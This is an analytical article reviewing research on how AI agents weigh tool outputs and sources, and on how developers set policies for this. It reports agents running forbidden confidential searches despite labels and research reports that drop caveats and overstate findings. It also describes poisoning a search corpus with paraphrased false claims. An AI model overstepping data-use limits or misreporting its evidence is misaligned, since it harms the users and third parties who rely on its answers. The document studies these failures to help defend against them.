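Combining the labels with the instruction had a larger effect than their separate effects would suggest. For one model, Gemma 4, the instruction alone had almost no effect and the labels alone cut use of the intrusive source by 3.6 percentage points, but together they cut it by 17 points. A plausible explanation is that the labels identified the intrusive source and the instruction gave the agent a reason to avoid it.

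Other differences may explain why these labels had more effect than the reliability labels. The agent saw them before it chose a source, and it had two good alternatives. In the test by Yang and colleagues, the model had already received the false answer when it read the label, and another search could easily return the same answer.

### Telling agents to check

An agent can also be instructed to question whatever its tools return. Yang and colleagues tested three such instructions on six models. "Compare" was to compare replies with the model's own knowledge and the demands of the task, "Verify" was to check conflicting replies with further tool calls, and "Disclose" was to report conflicts and explain the basis for the answer. Each cell below gives the adoption rate for false replies, followed by the model's accuracy when the replies were correct.

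| Instruction | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4%, 94.2% | 39.0%, 68.1% | 40.2%, 99.8% |
| Compare | 67.6%, 90.9% | 29.3%, 63.7% | 31.2%, 100.0% |
| Verify | 70.0%, 94.2% | 35.2%, 69.9% | 30.4%, 99.9% |
| Disclose | 72.0%, 93.3% | 38.0%, 66.4% | 38.6%, 99.9% |

"Compare" reduced adoption of false replies most for search and the sub-agent, but also made the models reject some correct ones. "Verify" helped less with false replies but did almost no harm when replies were right. All three are easy to add, but none comes close to solving the problem. The researchers' attempts to retrain models gave no better results overall.

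Pradhan and Goley studied why checking is so difficult. They gave six models a workplace message thread in which four sources estimated the same quantity, such as the share of customers a company keeps. One source disagreed with the rest, and the researchers varied how it supported its claim. In one version, the source reported a 95% confidence interval (a range showing the uncertainty in an estimate) of 74.97% to 75.03%, from a sample of 2,400. That is too precise for a sample of that size, which should give an interval more than 50 times as wide.

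When the models reviewed that claim on its own, they identified the flaw at least 95% of the time. A marketing claim had a subtler flaw, a statistical result too strong for the test to have produced, and no model caught it in more than 23% of reviews. The models also criticised something in every valid claim, so the researchers counted only reviews that identified the actual flaw.

In the message thread, the models hardly showed this ability. Adding valid statistics to a source's description of its method moved their estimates towards that source, and adding impossible statistics moved them about 74% as far. Sometimes a model noticed the problem but still relied on the source. In one case, an analyst put the share at 49% while the other sources put it at about 82%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the analyst's interval suspicious but decided to give the analysis "significant weight", and settled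 on 52% to 55%.

The researchers then asked the models to think critically, which made no real difference. Asking them to check whether the statistics were consistent, or giving them a checklist of the exact tests to apply, reduced several models' reliance on impossible statistics. But whenever a prompt clearly did this, it also reduced reliance on valid ones. On a scale from 0 (following the other sources) to 1 (following the dissenting one), the checklist lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score from 0.67 to 0.28 for impossible statistics and from 0.68 to 0.50 for valid ones. The checklist increased Qwen 32B's reliance on both.

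Pradhan and Goley conclude that the prompts produced blanket scepticism. That seems a little harsh, since Opus lost much more confidence in the impossible statistics than in the valid ones. The checklist was even more selective for GPT-5.4, whose confidence fell by 0.22 for the impossible statistics and 0.04 for the valid ones. But a developer would have to know the flaw in advance to write such a checklist, and even then the model would lose some confidence in good evidence.

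Agents may be better at using a second source than at judging the first. In a separate run of the colour-code task, Bronder gave Claude Opus 5 a tool for looking up the right code. The model used it in all 144 conversations and answered correctly every time. The check was free and never wrong. Checks outside a laboratory rarely are both, but a fund's own documents or an approved drug label come fairly close.

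### Which sources models favour

A source's name can affect an agent's choice even when the source carries no label. Schuster and colleagues asked 13 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) to choose between contradictory facts about invented people, places and organisations. The two facts were equally plausible, so the source was the only relevant difference. The models generally favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. They also favoured a fact with any named source over one without.

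Repetition could reverse this order. When the researchers showed one social media user's claim twice and a government agency's contrary claim once, all the models shifted towards the user's claim. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped but usually didn't restore the original order. This could easily affect an agent that compares several websites. If three sites had copied the same wrong exit charge from one another, the agent would see it three times and the fund's own figure once.

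The experiment was artificial because the models had to pick an answer without reasoning step by step. When the researchers let them decline, most still rarely did, but an agent doing real research has more options.

Khan and colleagues showed 12 models pairs of news stories, research papers or products with equivalent content, changing only which real outlet, journal or shop was named as the source. Some of the models' preferences were sensible. They chose the New England Journal of Medicine 96% of the time for health papers but only 19% for computer vision papers, so they took account of what the journal is known for.

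Other preferences made less sense. Some models favoured news sources with more followers, while others favoured those with fewer. Models also responded differently to a source's age in years and its founding date, which convey the same fact. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model, chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when it was identified by its full name, but only 53% when it was identified by its X handle. Models mostly failed to disregard the source when instructed to.

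These preferences can lead to worse choices for users. Song and colleagues had 12 models search the web for products, hotels and research papers. They first worked out which websites each model favoured by comparing items that met the same requirements and appeared in the same position on the page. All 12 favoured Walmart, for example, and half avoided Expedia. The researchers then looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other and the agent chose exactly one of the two.

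| The worse item came from | The better item came from | Worse item chosen (median) |
|---|---|---|
| A favoured site | An avoided site | 68% |
| A neutral site | A neutral site | 19% |
| An avoided site | A favoured site | 2% |

The site name may not explain the whole gap, because items from different websites also differ in ways that a list of requirements doesn't capture. To isolate the name's effect, the researchers swapped the site names on pairs of equally good items. In every model and domain, the same item did better under a favoured name, by 2.5 to 64.7 percentage points.

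The models favoured certain shops partly because information was missing. When a product's page gave no price, they sometimes reasoned that a favoured shop is usually cheap. Adding the same price to both products weakened the preference in all five models tested, by between 2.8 and 28.3 points. Telling the models that the website had no bearing on the price had almost no effect. Telling them that the other shop was usually cheap did weaken the preference, but it replaced one bias with another. Supplying the missing price was the better remedy, which is some encouragement to fill in status records.

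### How caveats get lost in summaries

An agent can choose a good source and still leave out the source's qualifications. Singha Roy and colleagues call one form of this *smoothing*, in which a conclusion drawn from several sources is stronger or broader than the sources justify. They studied research reports by seven AI systems. For each main claim, one AI agent searched the cited documents for support and another searched them for limits and contrary findings. An AI judge then scored the claim from 1 (faithful) to 5 (fundamentally misleading).

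Scores of 3 or more, which mean that a claim is materially misleading, were common for every system. They made up 23% to 32% of claims for the two GPT-5.6 systems, Luna and Sol, and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. The judge may have been too strict, since a human annotator who scored a sample agreed with only 62% of its verdicts of 3 or more. Even if many of those verdicts were wrong, misleading claims would still be widespread.

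The most common error was leaving out the conditions on a source's finding. One report said that a type of image model needed "substantially fewer parameters" and was less prone to overfitting (learning the training examples too closely). The papers it cited supported an efficiency advantage only in particular comparisons, and some found more overfitting when data were scarce. Another report claimed that a technique "fundamentally resolves" a problem, but the sources it cited showed that the technique only reduces the problem.

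One reason is that the agents rarely opened the pages they cited. Luna opened 19% of them and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, they relied on search results, which for Luna were extracts usually under 600 characters long, so they missed qualifications further down the page. The researchers therefore had both models rewrite their reports with the full text of the cited documents, with instructions to match each claim to the evidence, or with both.

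| Condition | Misleading claims, GPT-5.6 Luna | Misleading claims, Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search as usual | 29% | 61% |
| Instructions only | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents only | 23% | 51% |
| Both | 12% | 25% |

As with the privacy labels, information and instructions worked much better together than separately. A model can only keep a caveat it has seen, and even then it may drop the caveat unless someone has asked for it.

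Models also drop caveats when they summarise a text they have in full. Singha Roy and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Peters and Chin-Yee, who examined about 4,900 summaries of scientific texts by ten models. Most of the models generalised more broadly than the original texts, and their summaries were nearly five times as likely to do so as summaries written by people.

### What would carry over to regulatory labels

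Some of these findings don't depend on what a label is about. An agent that mentions a conflict in its reasoning but leaves it out of the answer could do the same with "not authorised in the UK". An agent that never opens a reliability score probably won't consult a regulator's register unprompted either. An agent could also easily drop the limits on a drug's approval by shortening "approved in the United States for adults" to "approved". A status label in a tool's reply would therefore probably have little effect if no instruction says what to do with it.

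The reliability tests are a poor guide to how agents would treat a missing licence. Yang and colleagues labelled only false results, so any fall in adoption was an improvement. If a source lacked a licence, an agent could also do worse by discarding correct information from it, such as yesterday's closing prices. The blanket scepticism in Pradhan and Goley's tests suggests that this could happen. It is just as possible that agents would mostly ignore the label, as they did with "Low". To settle the question, researchers would need to test agents with correct information from unlicensed sources and false information from licensed ones.

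The preference for government agencies suggests that official status would influence a model, but that experiment used invented agency names that the models couldn't check. A provider that falsely described itself as authorised might gain the same advantage. The preference could also mislead an honest agent, for instance by leading it to choose the official annual volume of US regulations over the more current online text.

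There is less evidence on territorial limits. The models in Khan and colleagues' study matched journals to topics, and Schuster and colleagues found that most models slightly favoured a newspaper from the same place as the subject. But a slight preference for local sources would not be enough for statutes, because a statute from the wrong place does not apply.

The privacy study is the best available guide to how agents treat use restrictions, and it is only partly reassuring. Its agents always had a permitted source, while the landlord's agent might have only the people-search tool. Without privacy guidance, the agents opened confidential sources in 30% of runs when the user was available to answer questions and in 45% when the user was unavailable, even though a public source would still have been enough. With both the label and the instruction, and the user available, they still opened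 confidential sources in 15% of runs. That rate may be tolerable for a privacy preference, but an employer whose agent ran a forbidden search on 15 of every 100 applicants could have broken the law 15 times.

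## When to use, check, disclose or decline

An agent needs to know which risks it may weigh against convenience and which it may not take at all. Someone idly curious about a share price can tolerate a small chance that it is wrong, but an employer can't tolerate an agent that runs a forbidden search on even a few applicants.

### Four policies

The simplest policy is to let the agent call only authorised or official sources. The best argument for it is that a deployer can write the list in advance and enforce it in software, an auditor can inspect it, and the agent can't bypass it, however persuasive a web page is. This argument holds even if licensed providers are no more accurate than others. These controls matter because agents judge sources badly. In the experiments with false search results, even frontier models repeated about half of them.

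A policy of calling only authorised sources would leave many questions without a source, because many activities need no licence. An official text can also be older than an unofficial one, as the official Code of Federal Regulations can be older than the unofficial eCFR. An agent barred from calling an unlicensed price feed might answer from its model's training data instead, which also has no official status and is probably older than the feed. The policy could be extended to allow unlicensed sources that the deployer has tested. That would suit a pharmacy's assistant, which may need only a dozen sources, but the agent would then be relying more on the deployer's tests than on anyone's licence.

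An agent can't choose sources by accuracy alone, because some accurate sources aren't permitted for some uses. An accurate people-search profile, for example, is still off limits for choosing a tenant. Having the agent weigh the legal penalty against the benefit of using the profile wouldn't fix this, because it would run the search whenever nobody was likely to find out, and the calculation would leave out the rejected tenant's loss. A developer could instead have the agent check permission first, then judge the permitted sources only by accuracy. A wrong exit charge costs a saver the same whether a regulator or a hobbyist published it, and this policy wouldn't reject good data for want of a licence or accept bad data because of a government logo. However, an agent often can't tell how accurate a source is when it calls it.

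Under a disclosure policy, the agent may use any source as long as it tells the user the source's status. There is a good case for letting users decide, because they often know things the agent doesn't, such as whether a figure is for a pub argument or a contract. The main worry is that this leaves the checking to the person least able to do it. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes AI companies' warnings about legal advice as a way to shift liability to users, and a deployer could use "source not authorised" in the same way. Disclosure works better if the note gives the user something specific to do. It is also the only option when the decision depends on facts the agent can't know, such as whether a tenant will end up in court.

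Finally, the agent could vary its standard with the stakes and with whether a professional will review the answer. The American Bar Association takes roughly this approach to lawyers' use of AI. This approach focuses effort where errors would do the most harm, but the agent has to guess the stakes. "What does this fund charge for leaving early?" might come from a student or from someone about to move £80,000. Review can also become a formality if the agent checks less because an adviser will look at the answer, and the adviser checks less because the agent seems careful. Developers can reduce both problems by setting the standard for each type of task in advance, having the agent ask when the stakes are unclear, and making it tell the reviewer what it hasn't checked.

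Varying the standard is the best of these policies for sources the agent may use, provided the agent can apply it. Its supporters and those who prefer a fixed list disagree mainly about how well agents judge sources, so the right choice may change as models improve.

### How far developers tell models to trust tools

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks the instructions a model may receive. OpenAI's rules come first, then those of the developer who builds on the model, then the user's. Tool outputs have no authority by default, so a model should treat any instruction in them as information.

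The rule is meant to stop attackers from planting commands in web pages, but it also affects how a model should read disclaimers. "Do not rely on openFDA to make decisions regarding medical care" is an instruction in a tool's output. A model doesn't have to obey it, but can infer from it that the publisher doesn't vouch for the data for that use. A ban on screening tenants also has no authority as an instruction, but the agent should respect it because it is evidence that a law or contract forbids the use, and OpenAI separately tells models to stay within the law.

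According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the October 2025 version clarified that relevant tool outputs may carry implicit authority when this fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. A model should follow instructions that are clearly intended and low-risk, ignore unrelated ones, and ask about those that might be intended but could do serious harm. Otherwise it should make its best guess and "loudly call out the assumption and uncertainty in the final answer". For example, if a drug database's reply included a request that applications credit the publisher, a model could do so.

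Whether to believe a tool is a separate question from whether to obey it. OpenAI tells models to assess both the tool and whoever is at the other end of the call, a distinction much like that between a wrapper and a publisher. This guidance mainly concerns what the agent sends out. In one example, a user gives their income and social security number and asks about a tax credit. A web page recommends a "verification" link that would include both, and the model should keep looking for a more legitimate source. OpenAI also recommends that developers tell the model enough about each tool to judge its trustworthiness, and a status record would provide that information.

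Another of OpenAI's examples shows how hard it is to judge the facts themselves. When a user asks for the population of Paraguay, OpenAI approves of a model that searches the web and reports about 6.97 million from Worldometer, a private website that bases its figure on United Nations data. It disapproves of one that gives 6.11 million from the 2022 national census, because that knowledge is probably out of date. But the first figure is 14% higher, far more than two or three years of population growth could explain. The sources evidently differ on the 2022 population itself, and the newer date doesn't show which is right. A careful agent would give both figures and explain that one is a census count and the other an estimate.

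OpenAI says it added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" when it revised its Model Spec in August 2026. It acknowledges in the Spec that its production models do not yet fully reflect it.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its model Claude, and Anthropic uses it in training. It contains a few hard constraints but mostly describes factors for Claude to weigh. Anthropic compares this to trusting experienced senior professionals to use their judgement rather than follow rigid checklists. Claude should also use judgement with tools. It can reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should be sceptical of low-quality websites. It should treat instructions in search results and tool outputs as information. Anthropic may give Claude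 further guidelines on subjects such as medical advice and tool integrations.

### Where advice normally needs a licence

For legal, medical and financial questions, OpenAI tells models to give users information and a concise disclaimer, but to leave definitive advice to licensed professionals. A user who asks "should I buy Acme stock?" should get help thinking through the decision and an offer to look up analysts' reports. OpenAI counts it as a violation if the model merely explains that it isn't a licensed adviser and lists things to consider. If a user gets dizzy when standing up, the model should describe the likely cause and when to see a doctor, but not state "You have orthostatic hypotension."

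A developer can override this default, but only within the companies' usage policies. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid building or offering AI tools that give other people "tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. The previous wording, which Bloomberg Government quotes, covered any "provision" of such advice. The new wording seems to leave out a person who asks ChatGPT about their own medicines. The policies also forbid implying that the AI itself holds professional credentials, and automating high-stakes actions without human review in areas such as medicine, law, credit, housing and employment.

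Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since 12 November 2026 according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas, has more detailed rules for high-risk recommendations. Before a recommendation reaches someone who might rely on it, a qualified person must meaningfully review it and have the authority to change it. The recipient must also know that AI helped produce it. High-risk recommendations include whether to start or stop a medicine, whether to buy or sell a particular investment, what to do in a specific legal matter, and how to rank applicants for a flat. General information, such as what a law says or how a treatment works, is exempt as long as the AI doesn't apply it to the person's circumstances.

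Suppose the pharmacy chain's assistant runs on Claude. It can explain how aspirin and warfarin interact without a review, but a qualified person must first approve any answer that tells a particular customer to take or avoid aspirin. At two in the morning, the chain may have nobody to do that, so the assistant should give the label's warning and direct the customer to a pharmacist. The policy is less clear when a person asks Claude directly, because the same person has to arrange the review and relies on the answer.

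### First, is the use permitted?

The usage policies treat some conditions as fixed whatever the quality of the answer, and an agent can treat its sources in the same way. Before it calls a source, it should ask:

- Does the law require a source with a particular status for this user and purpose?
- Does a use restriction or data licence forbid this use, or forbid it in this place?
- May the provider serve this user?
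- Would the agent have to state something false, such as the purpose of a search, to get the data?
- Would the answer itself need a professional's review?

If the use isn't permitted, the agent should look for another source or do the part of the task that is allowed, even if the original source is accurate. The landlord's agent can order a tenant report from a company that follows the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Anthropic makes users responsible for what their agents do through tools, and forbids them from circumventing the terms of other platforms.

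A strict first step could do harm if the agent treated every stern sentence as a ban. A denial of liability is not a ban, so the agent can continue after reading one. If the wording is ambiguous, like LSEG's "not intended for trading purposes", a firm's agent should ask the deployer, who can read the contract.

Restrictions on a source are harder to apply in an emergency. If someone has taken an overdose and the best information is in a database licensed only for research, few people would want the agent to withhold it. OpenAI leaves room for this by telling models to stay within the law but still provide safety-critical information where its basic principles require it. The exception depends on the danger to the person's life, since the database's accuracy alone wouldn't justify it.

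A use restriction can also conflict with OpenAI's rule that a model should never ask users about their intent in order to decide whether to refuse. With people-search data, the purpose determines whether the search is legal. An agent could avoid the conflict by asking in order to choose the right tool, without accusing anyone: "Is this for a tenancy or a job? Those need a different kind of report." OpenAI also bars models from acting as enforcers of the law, so an agent that finds an apparently unlicensed provider should tell its user rather than report the provider to a regulator.

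### Then compare expected losses

If the use is permitted, the agent can choose the option with the lowest expected cost. Let *p* be the chance that the source is wrong, *L* the loss if the user acts on the error, *c* the cost of a check, *d* the share of errors that the check catches, and *D* the cost to the user of getting no answer. Then:

```
use silently:     p × L
check, then use:  c + (1 − d) × p × L
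decline:          D
```

As an invented example, suppose there is a 5% chance of an error, a check costs £10 and catches 80% of errors, and declining costs the user £60 in time and trouble.

| Option | If an error costs £2,000 | If an error costs £100 |
|---|---|---|
| Use silently | 5% × 2,000 = £100 | 5% × 100 = £5 |
| Check, then use | 10 + 20% × 100 = £30 | 10 + 20% × 5 = £11 |
| Decline | £60 | £60 |

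The agent should check when £2,000 is at risk but answer without checking when £100 is at risk, because a check then costs more than it saves.

The agent rarely knows *L* precisely, but it may only need a range. A check is worthwhile when the expected loss it prevents, 80% × 5% × *L*, is more than its £10 cost, which is true when *L* is above £250. Declining becomes the cheapest option when the expected cost of a checked answer is more than £60, which happens when *L* is above £5,000. If the chance of an error were 1% rather than 5%, those thresholds would rise to £1,250 and £25,000.

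The quality of the check matters a great deal when the stakes are high. In the case of the advice firm's client who lost £4,000 to a wrong exit charge, the expected cost using the same numbers is £200 for silent use, £50 for the check and £60 for declining. If the agent instead opened the fund's own documents, and this caught 99% of errors for the same £10, the expected cost would fall to £12.

The table leaves out two costs of checking. A check may reveal a conflict that the agent can't resolve, so it has to decline. If that happened with every error caught in the £2,000 case, it would add 4% × £60, or £2.40. Checks can also make an agent reject correct answers, as verification prompts sometimes did in experiments. If the agent wrongly rejected 5% of the correct answers, that would add about £2.85. With both added, checking would cost about £35, still well below £60.

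#### Adding disclosure or a reviewer

By the same arithmetic, disclosure is a poor substitute for a check that the agent can do itself. Suppose the agent uses the source without checking but adds a warning. Reading the warning costs the user £1 in time, and one user in ten then looks the figure up, at the same cost and with the same success as the agent. The expected cost in the £2,000 case is 1 + 1 + 92, or £94, only slightly less than with no warning. If the warning were clear enough to make half the users check, the expected cost would be £66, still more than twice that of the agent checking.

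A professional reviewer changes the calculation more. If an adviser catches 90% of errors before they reach the client, the expected loss falls from £100 to £10. A £10 check by the agent would then save only £8, less than it costs. But if the adviser catches only half, the agent's check would save £40. With these numbers, the agent should skip the check only if the adviser catches more than 87.5% of errors. Few firms will have measured their advisers' catch rate, and an adviser who sees only the agent's summary will probably catch less than that.

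#### What an average leaves out

A 5% chance of losing £2,000 has the same expected cost as a certain loss of £100. A developer can average such losses over millions of users, but the patient who has a serious bleed bears the whole harm. The agent should therefore check when the possible harm is severe or irreversible, even if checking has the higher expected cost. It should also count losses to people other than the user, such as the job applicant in a background check.

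When a request is ambiguous, OpenAI already asks models to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking the user. In agentic tasks with unclear goals, models should try to minimise irreversible harm. An agent could apply the same approach to its sources.

### Why two copies are not a check

Checking one source against another catches an error only if the second source doesn't repeat it. Suppose two websites publish fund charges and each is wrong 5% of the time. If they compile their figures independently, both will be wrong 0.25% of the time, and they will give the same wrong figure in perhaps one of every ten such cases. So if the two sites agree, the chance that they are wrong is about 1 in 3,600.

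Suppose both sites copy the same feed without adding errors. They will always agree, and the chance that they are wrong is still 5%. In the £2,000 case, the agent has spent £10 and prevented no errors, so the expected cost is £110, more than if it had used the first site silently. It may also tell the user that "two sources confirm" the figure, which makes the user less likely to look it up.

Many cases are in between. If four-fifths of the first site's errors come from the feed and the rest from its own typing, a second site that uses the same feed can catch at most a fifth of the errors. The check then costs at least £10 + £80 = £90, and declining would be better.

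Sites seldom disclose that they share a feed, but an agent can look for signs, such as identical typing errors, the same unusual rounding, matching update times or a credit to the same data company. Some copying is deliberate, and Anthropic forbids using its products to build networks of sites that pose as unaffiliated sources and corroborate the same claims to mislead search engines or AI systems. An agent that counted matching websites would be easy to fool, so it should trace the claim to its origin where it can, for example by checking the fund's own documents rather than ten comparison sites.

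### Three sources and what the user should read

#### An unregistered price feed that matches the exchange

A saver asks for yesterday's closing price of a share, and the agent has a feed from a company that is not on any regulator's register. The saver doesn't need an authorised source for past prices, so the agent may use the feed if the data licence allows it to display them. The agent then compares the price with the exchange's own figure. The feed may well have copied the exchange, but the check still works here because the closing price is by definition the one the exchange set.

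An agent that will use the feed often can test it once instead of checking every price. Suppose it checks 100 past closing prices and finds no errors. If the feed got 3% of its prices wrong at random, it would pass this test less than 5% of the time, so the true error rate is probably below 3%. But the test covers only closing prices, so the feed's live prices could still be 20 minutes late.

The user should see:

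> This is yesterday's closing price from Example Feed, and it matches the exchange's own figure.

The sentence leaves out the company's registration because it is irrelevant to the price. The registration would belong in an answer about the share tips on the company's website.

#### A foreign drug label

A patient in Germany asks an agent whether they can take aspirin with a prescription drug. The agent finds only the drug's US label, which it is allowed to read and quote. A wrong answer could lead to a serious bleed, so the agent must not use the label without disclosing that it is a US one. But declining to answer could be just as dangerous if the patient takes the aspirin anyway.

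If the label warns of bleeding, the agent can pass the warning on at once, because a false alarm leads to little more than an unnecessary call to a pharmacist. If the label has no warning about aspirin, the agent shouldn't tell the patient that the combination is safe. A wrapper may have dropped the section, the German product may differ, and false reassurance could put the patient in hospital. The agent should look for the German leaflet and, if it can't find one, leave the question to a pharmacist.

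If the label does carry the warning, the user should see:

> The US label warns of bleeding if you take this drug with aspirin, so ask a pharmacist before combining them, and follow your German leaflet for doses.

"I used a US source" would be true as well, but it wouldn't tell the patient which parts of the answer to doubt.

#### An unofficial statute text

Suppose a tenant in New Jersey asks how much notice a landlord must give, and the agent finds a copy of the New Jersey statute on a law firm's website. The agent may quote the statute, but telling the tenant how to respond to a particular eviction notice would be legal advice. The main risk in quoting it is that the legislature has amended the law since the firm copied it. The agent should check the copy against the legislature's own text, because another law firm's website might have the same old version.

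If the texts match, the agent can cite the legislature and doesn't need to mention the copy. If it can't open the legislature's text, the user should see:

> This wording comes from an unofficial copy dated 1 March 2026, so it's worth checking the legislature's current text before you rely on this wording in a dispute.

The date shows the tenant how old the copy is, and the last clause lets a reader who is only curious stop there. If a lawyer wants the same passage for a court filing, the agent should get the official text before drafting anything.

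### When disclosures become noise

Disclosures work only if people read them. OpenAI warns that asking users to confirm trivial actions could teach them to confirm everything automatically. Users can likewise learn to ignore disclosures that appear too often. Suppose a user reads 100 answers, five of which are wrong, and is willing to check only five. If the agent puts a warning on all 100, the user has to pick at random and will find an average of 0.25 errors. If the agent puts warnings on only ten answers, including four of the wrong ones, and the user checks five of those ten, the user will find an average of two errors. That is eight times as many, even though one wrong answer carries no warning.

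OpenAI's rule of thumb is that a model should express uncertainty when doing so would, or should, affect what the user does. It ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. A needless caveat therefore makes a right answer worse. OpenAI says it updated GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 partly to reduce unnecessary caveats. Developers who cut caveats to make conversation smoother should make sure they keep the ones about drug doses.

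A disclosure that would be equally true of every answer, such as "This information comes from a third party and may be inaccurate," probably doesn't help the user. Facts that never change can go in the interface or at the start of a conversation, where Anthropic requires consumer chatbots to disclose that they are AI. The agent should also drop a warning once it has resolved the doubt, as with the statute that matched the official text, and avoid repeating one in the same conversation unless the user's purpose changes. For example, a tenant who has seen the note about an unofficial copy doesn't need it after every follow-up question, but does need it again if they ask the agent to draft a letter to the landlord.

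Professionals need more than one sentence of disclosure because they have to review the basis for the answer. The same detail would make it easy for a patient to miss the advice to call a pharmacist.

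## Training and testing how agents trust sources

A developer who wants an agent to check permission first and then weigh the risk of error needs a precise target for training and testing. A source's regulatory status should change what the agent does only where the law or the risk of harm makes it relevant. For example, status matters when a bank's agent picks a credit rating for a capital calculation, but not when a saver asks for yesterday's closing price.

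### What standard training methods achieved

Prompts and labels only slightly reduced how often agents repeated false search results, so Yang and colleagues also retrained three open-weight models. They used three standard methods:

- *Supervised fine-tuning* trains a model to imitate example answers.
- *Preference optimisation* gives the model pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely.
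- *Reinforcement learning* has the model produce its own answers and rewards the good ones.

The researchers used 194 successful searches with correct results for fine-tuning. A version "with recovery" added 64 searches in which a model had resisted a false result. Preference optimisation used 327 pairs of answers, one resisting a false result and the other repeating it. For reinforcement learning, the researchers paired each of 452 questions with both correct and false results, and rewarded correct answers in either case.

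Each cell below gives the change in the adoption rate for false results, followed by the change in accuracy when results were correct, both in percentage points.

| Training | Qwen3-30B | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | −1.2, −1.2 | +12.1, −11.0 | −6.1, −7.2 |
| Fine-tuning with recovery | −4.5, −2.2 | +9.7, −8.9 | +4.4, −3.6 |
| Preference optimisation | −4.7, −1.7 | −1.4, −0.7 | −1.1, −0.2 |
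| Reinforcement learning | −2.5, −0.7 | +2.4, +0.2 | +0.8, 0.0 |

Only preference optimisation lowered adoption in all three models. The largest drop was 4.7 points, from 83.1% to 78.4%, and came with a 1.7-point loss of accuracy that could be due to chance. The adoption drops in the other two models could also be due to chance. Fine-tuning reduced Gemma's adoption by more, but reduced its accuracy by even more. Reinforcement learning did almost no harm and had no clear benefit.

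The researchers also trained the smaller Gemma-4-12B by distillation, in which one model learns to match another's output. Its accuracy with correct results fell from 93.1% to between 58.6% and 73.0%, and its adoption rate rose slightly.

These were small training runs. GPT-OSS and Gemma also learned partly from examples that Qwen had written, which may explain some of the lost accuracy. Larger runs might do better, but a plausible false result would still look just like a true one, so a model can resist it only if it already knows the answer or checks. Much of this training started with the search result already provided, so it probably gave the models little practice in looking further.

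### When a source's name becomes a shortcut

Training can also teach a model to trust a source for the wrong reason. After finding that agents often pick worse items from favoured websites, Song and colleagues tested whether training could create such a preference. They used preference optimisation to train three small models on 5,000 pairs of products, always marking the product that better met the shopper's request as the preferred choice. They labelled the products with invented shop names and varied how often the better product came from one particular shop.

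When that shop had the better product in 80% of training pairs, the models later chose its product over an equally good one 70% to 75% of the time. When it had the better product in 20% of pairs, they chose its product about a quarter of the time. With an even split, they showed no preference.

Training on an even split also removed a preference the models already had. Before training, they chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy or AliExpress in 54% to 63% of tests with equally good products. After this training, they did so in 50% to 52%.

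A model could plausibly learn "licensed means correct" in the same way, though nobody seems to have tested this. A developer collecting training examples in finance will probably take most of the good answers from registered firms and official websites, and many of the bad ones from scams. A model trained on these examples might accept a registered firm's mistake or discard correct prices from an unregistered feed.

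The closest evidence comes from fact-checking. In *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) gave models claims to judge, along with evidence labeled by source reliability. They swapped the "high" and "low" labels without changing the evidence. In their view, the swap should affect the model's confidence and whether it asks for more evidence, but not its verdict.

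Confidence and requests for evidence each moved in the right direction in 49 of 50 comparisons. But swapping the label also changed 4% to 23% of the Qwen3 models' confident verdicts. In one case, a model given two figures from the US immigration enforcement agency's website accepted a claim that the agency had removed thousands of gang members. When the same figures carried a "low" label, its verdict changed to not enough information.

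Reinforcement learning made this worse in the larger of two Qwen3 models, raising verdict changes from 10.5% to 15.0% in the main test, even though the labels were not part of the reward. Every training claim with a low-reliability source happened to be false, so the model may have learned the link from the data.

As a remedy, Su and colleagues showed the model each claim twice, with original and swapped labels but the same correct verdict. In the smaller model, this reduced verdict changes by 7% to 35% in four of six settings, without hurting accuracy. They detected no effect in the larger model, which had only 8 billion parameters. Balancing the data is promising, but there is no evidence yet that it would work in a frontier model.

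For regulatory status, a developer would need two kinds of paired examples, with each pair differing only in whether a source is labelled "authorised" or "unauthorised". The label should not change the right answer to a question about a closing price, but it should change which source the agent uses for a bank's capital calculation. Training only on the first kind might teach the agent to ignore regulatory registers altogether.

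### Teaching agents to look further

Some researchers have trained agents to look for better evidence. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) added several paraphrases of one false claim to a copy of Wikipedia that agents searched, and left the passage with the right answer in place. Eight paraphrases overturned 58% to 73% of the answers that agents had previously got right.

The main problem was that agents stopped searching too soon. Three agents that the researchers examined closely repeated the false claim in 25% to 34% of the cases where they found the original passage, and in 70% to 85% of the cases where they didn't.

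Yang, Zeng and Li first trained a model on examples of searches that continued past the paraphrases. They then used reinforcement learning with these main rewards:

- 1 for a right answer after finding the original passage, or for declining when the researchers had deleted that passage;
- 0 for declining a question that it could have answered;
- −λ for a wrong answer, where λ is a penalty that the developer chooses.

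If *p* is the chance that an answer is right, answering is better than declining when

```
p × 1 − (1 − p) × λ > 0,   which means   p > λ / (1 + λ)
```

The researchers set λ, the penalty for a wrong answer, to 0.1, so answering scores better on average than declining whenever *p*, the chance of being right, is above 9%. For a drug dose, a developer might want the agent to be 95% sure, which would require a λ of 19. Ordinary training often gives both wrong answers and refusals a score of 0, which makes λ 0, so any guess that might be right scores better on average than declining. When the researchers trained a model this way, the share of questions it declined after they deleted the evidence fell from 47% to between 3% and 14%.

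A common step in reinforcement learning can cancel the penalty for wrong answers. The training software scores a group of attempts at one question, then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two attempts decline to answer and two are wrong, their scores are 0, 0, −λ and −λ. After the adjustment they are +1, +1, −1 and −1, whatever the value of λ. The researchers therefore left out the division.

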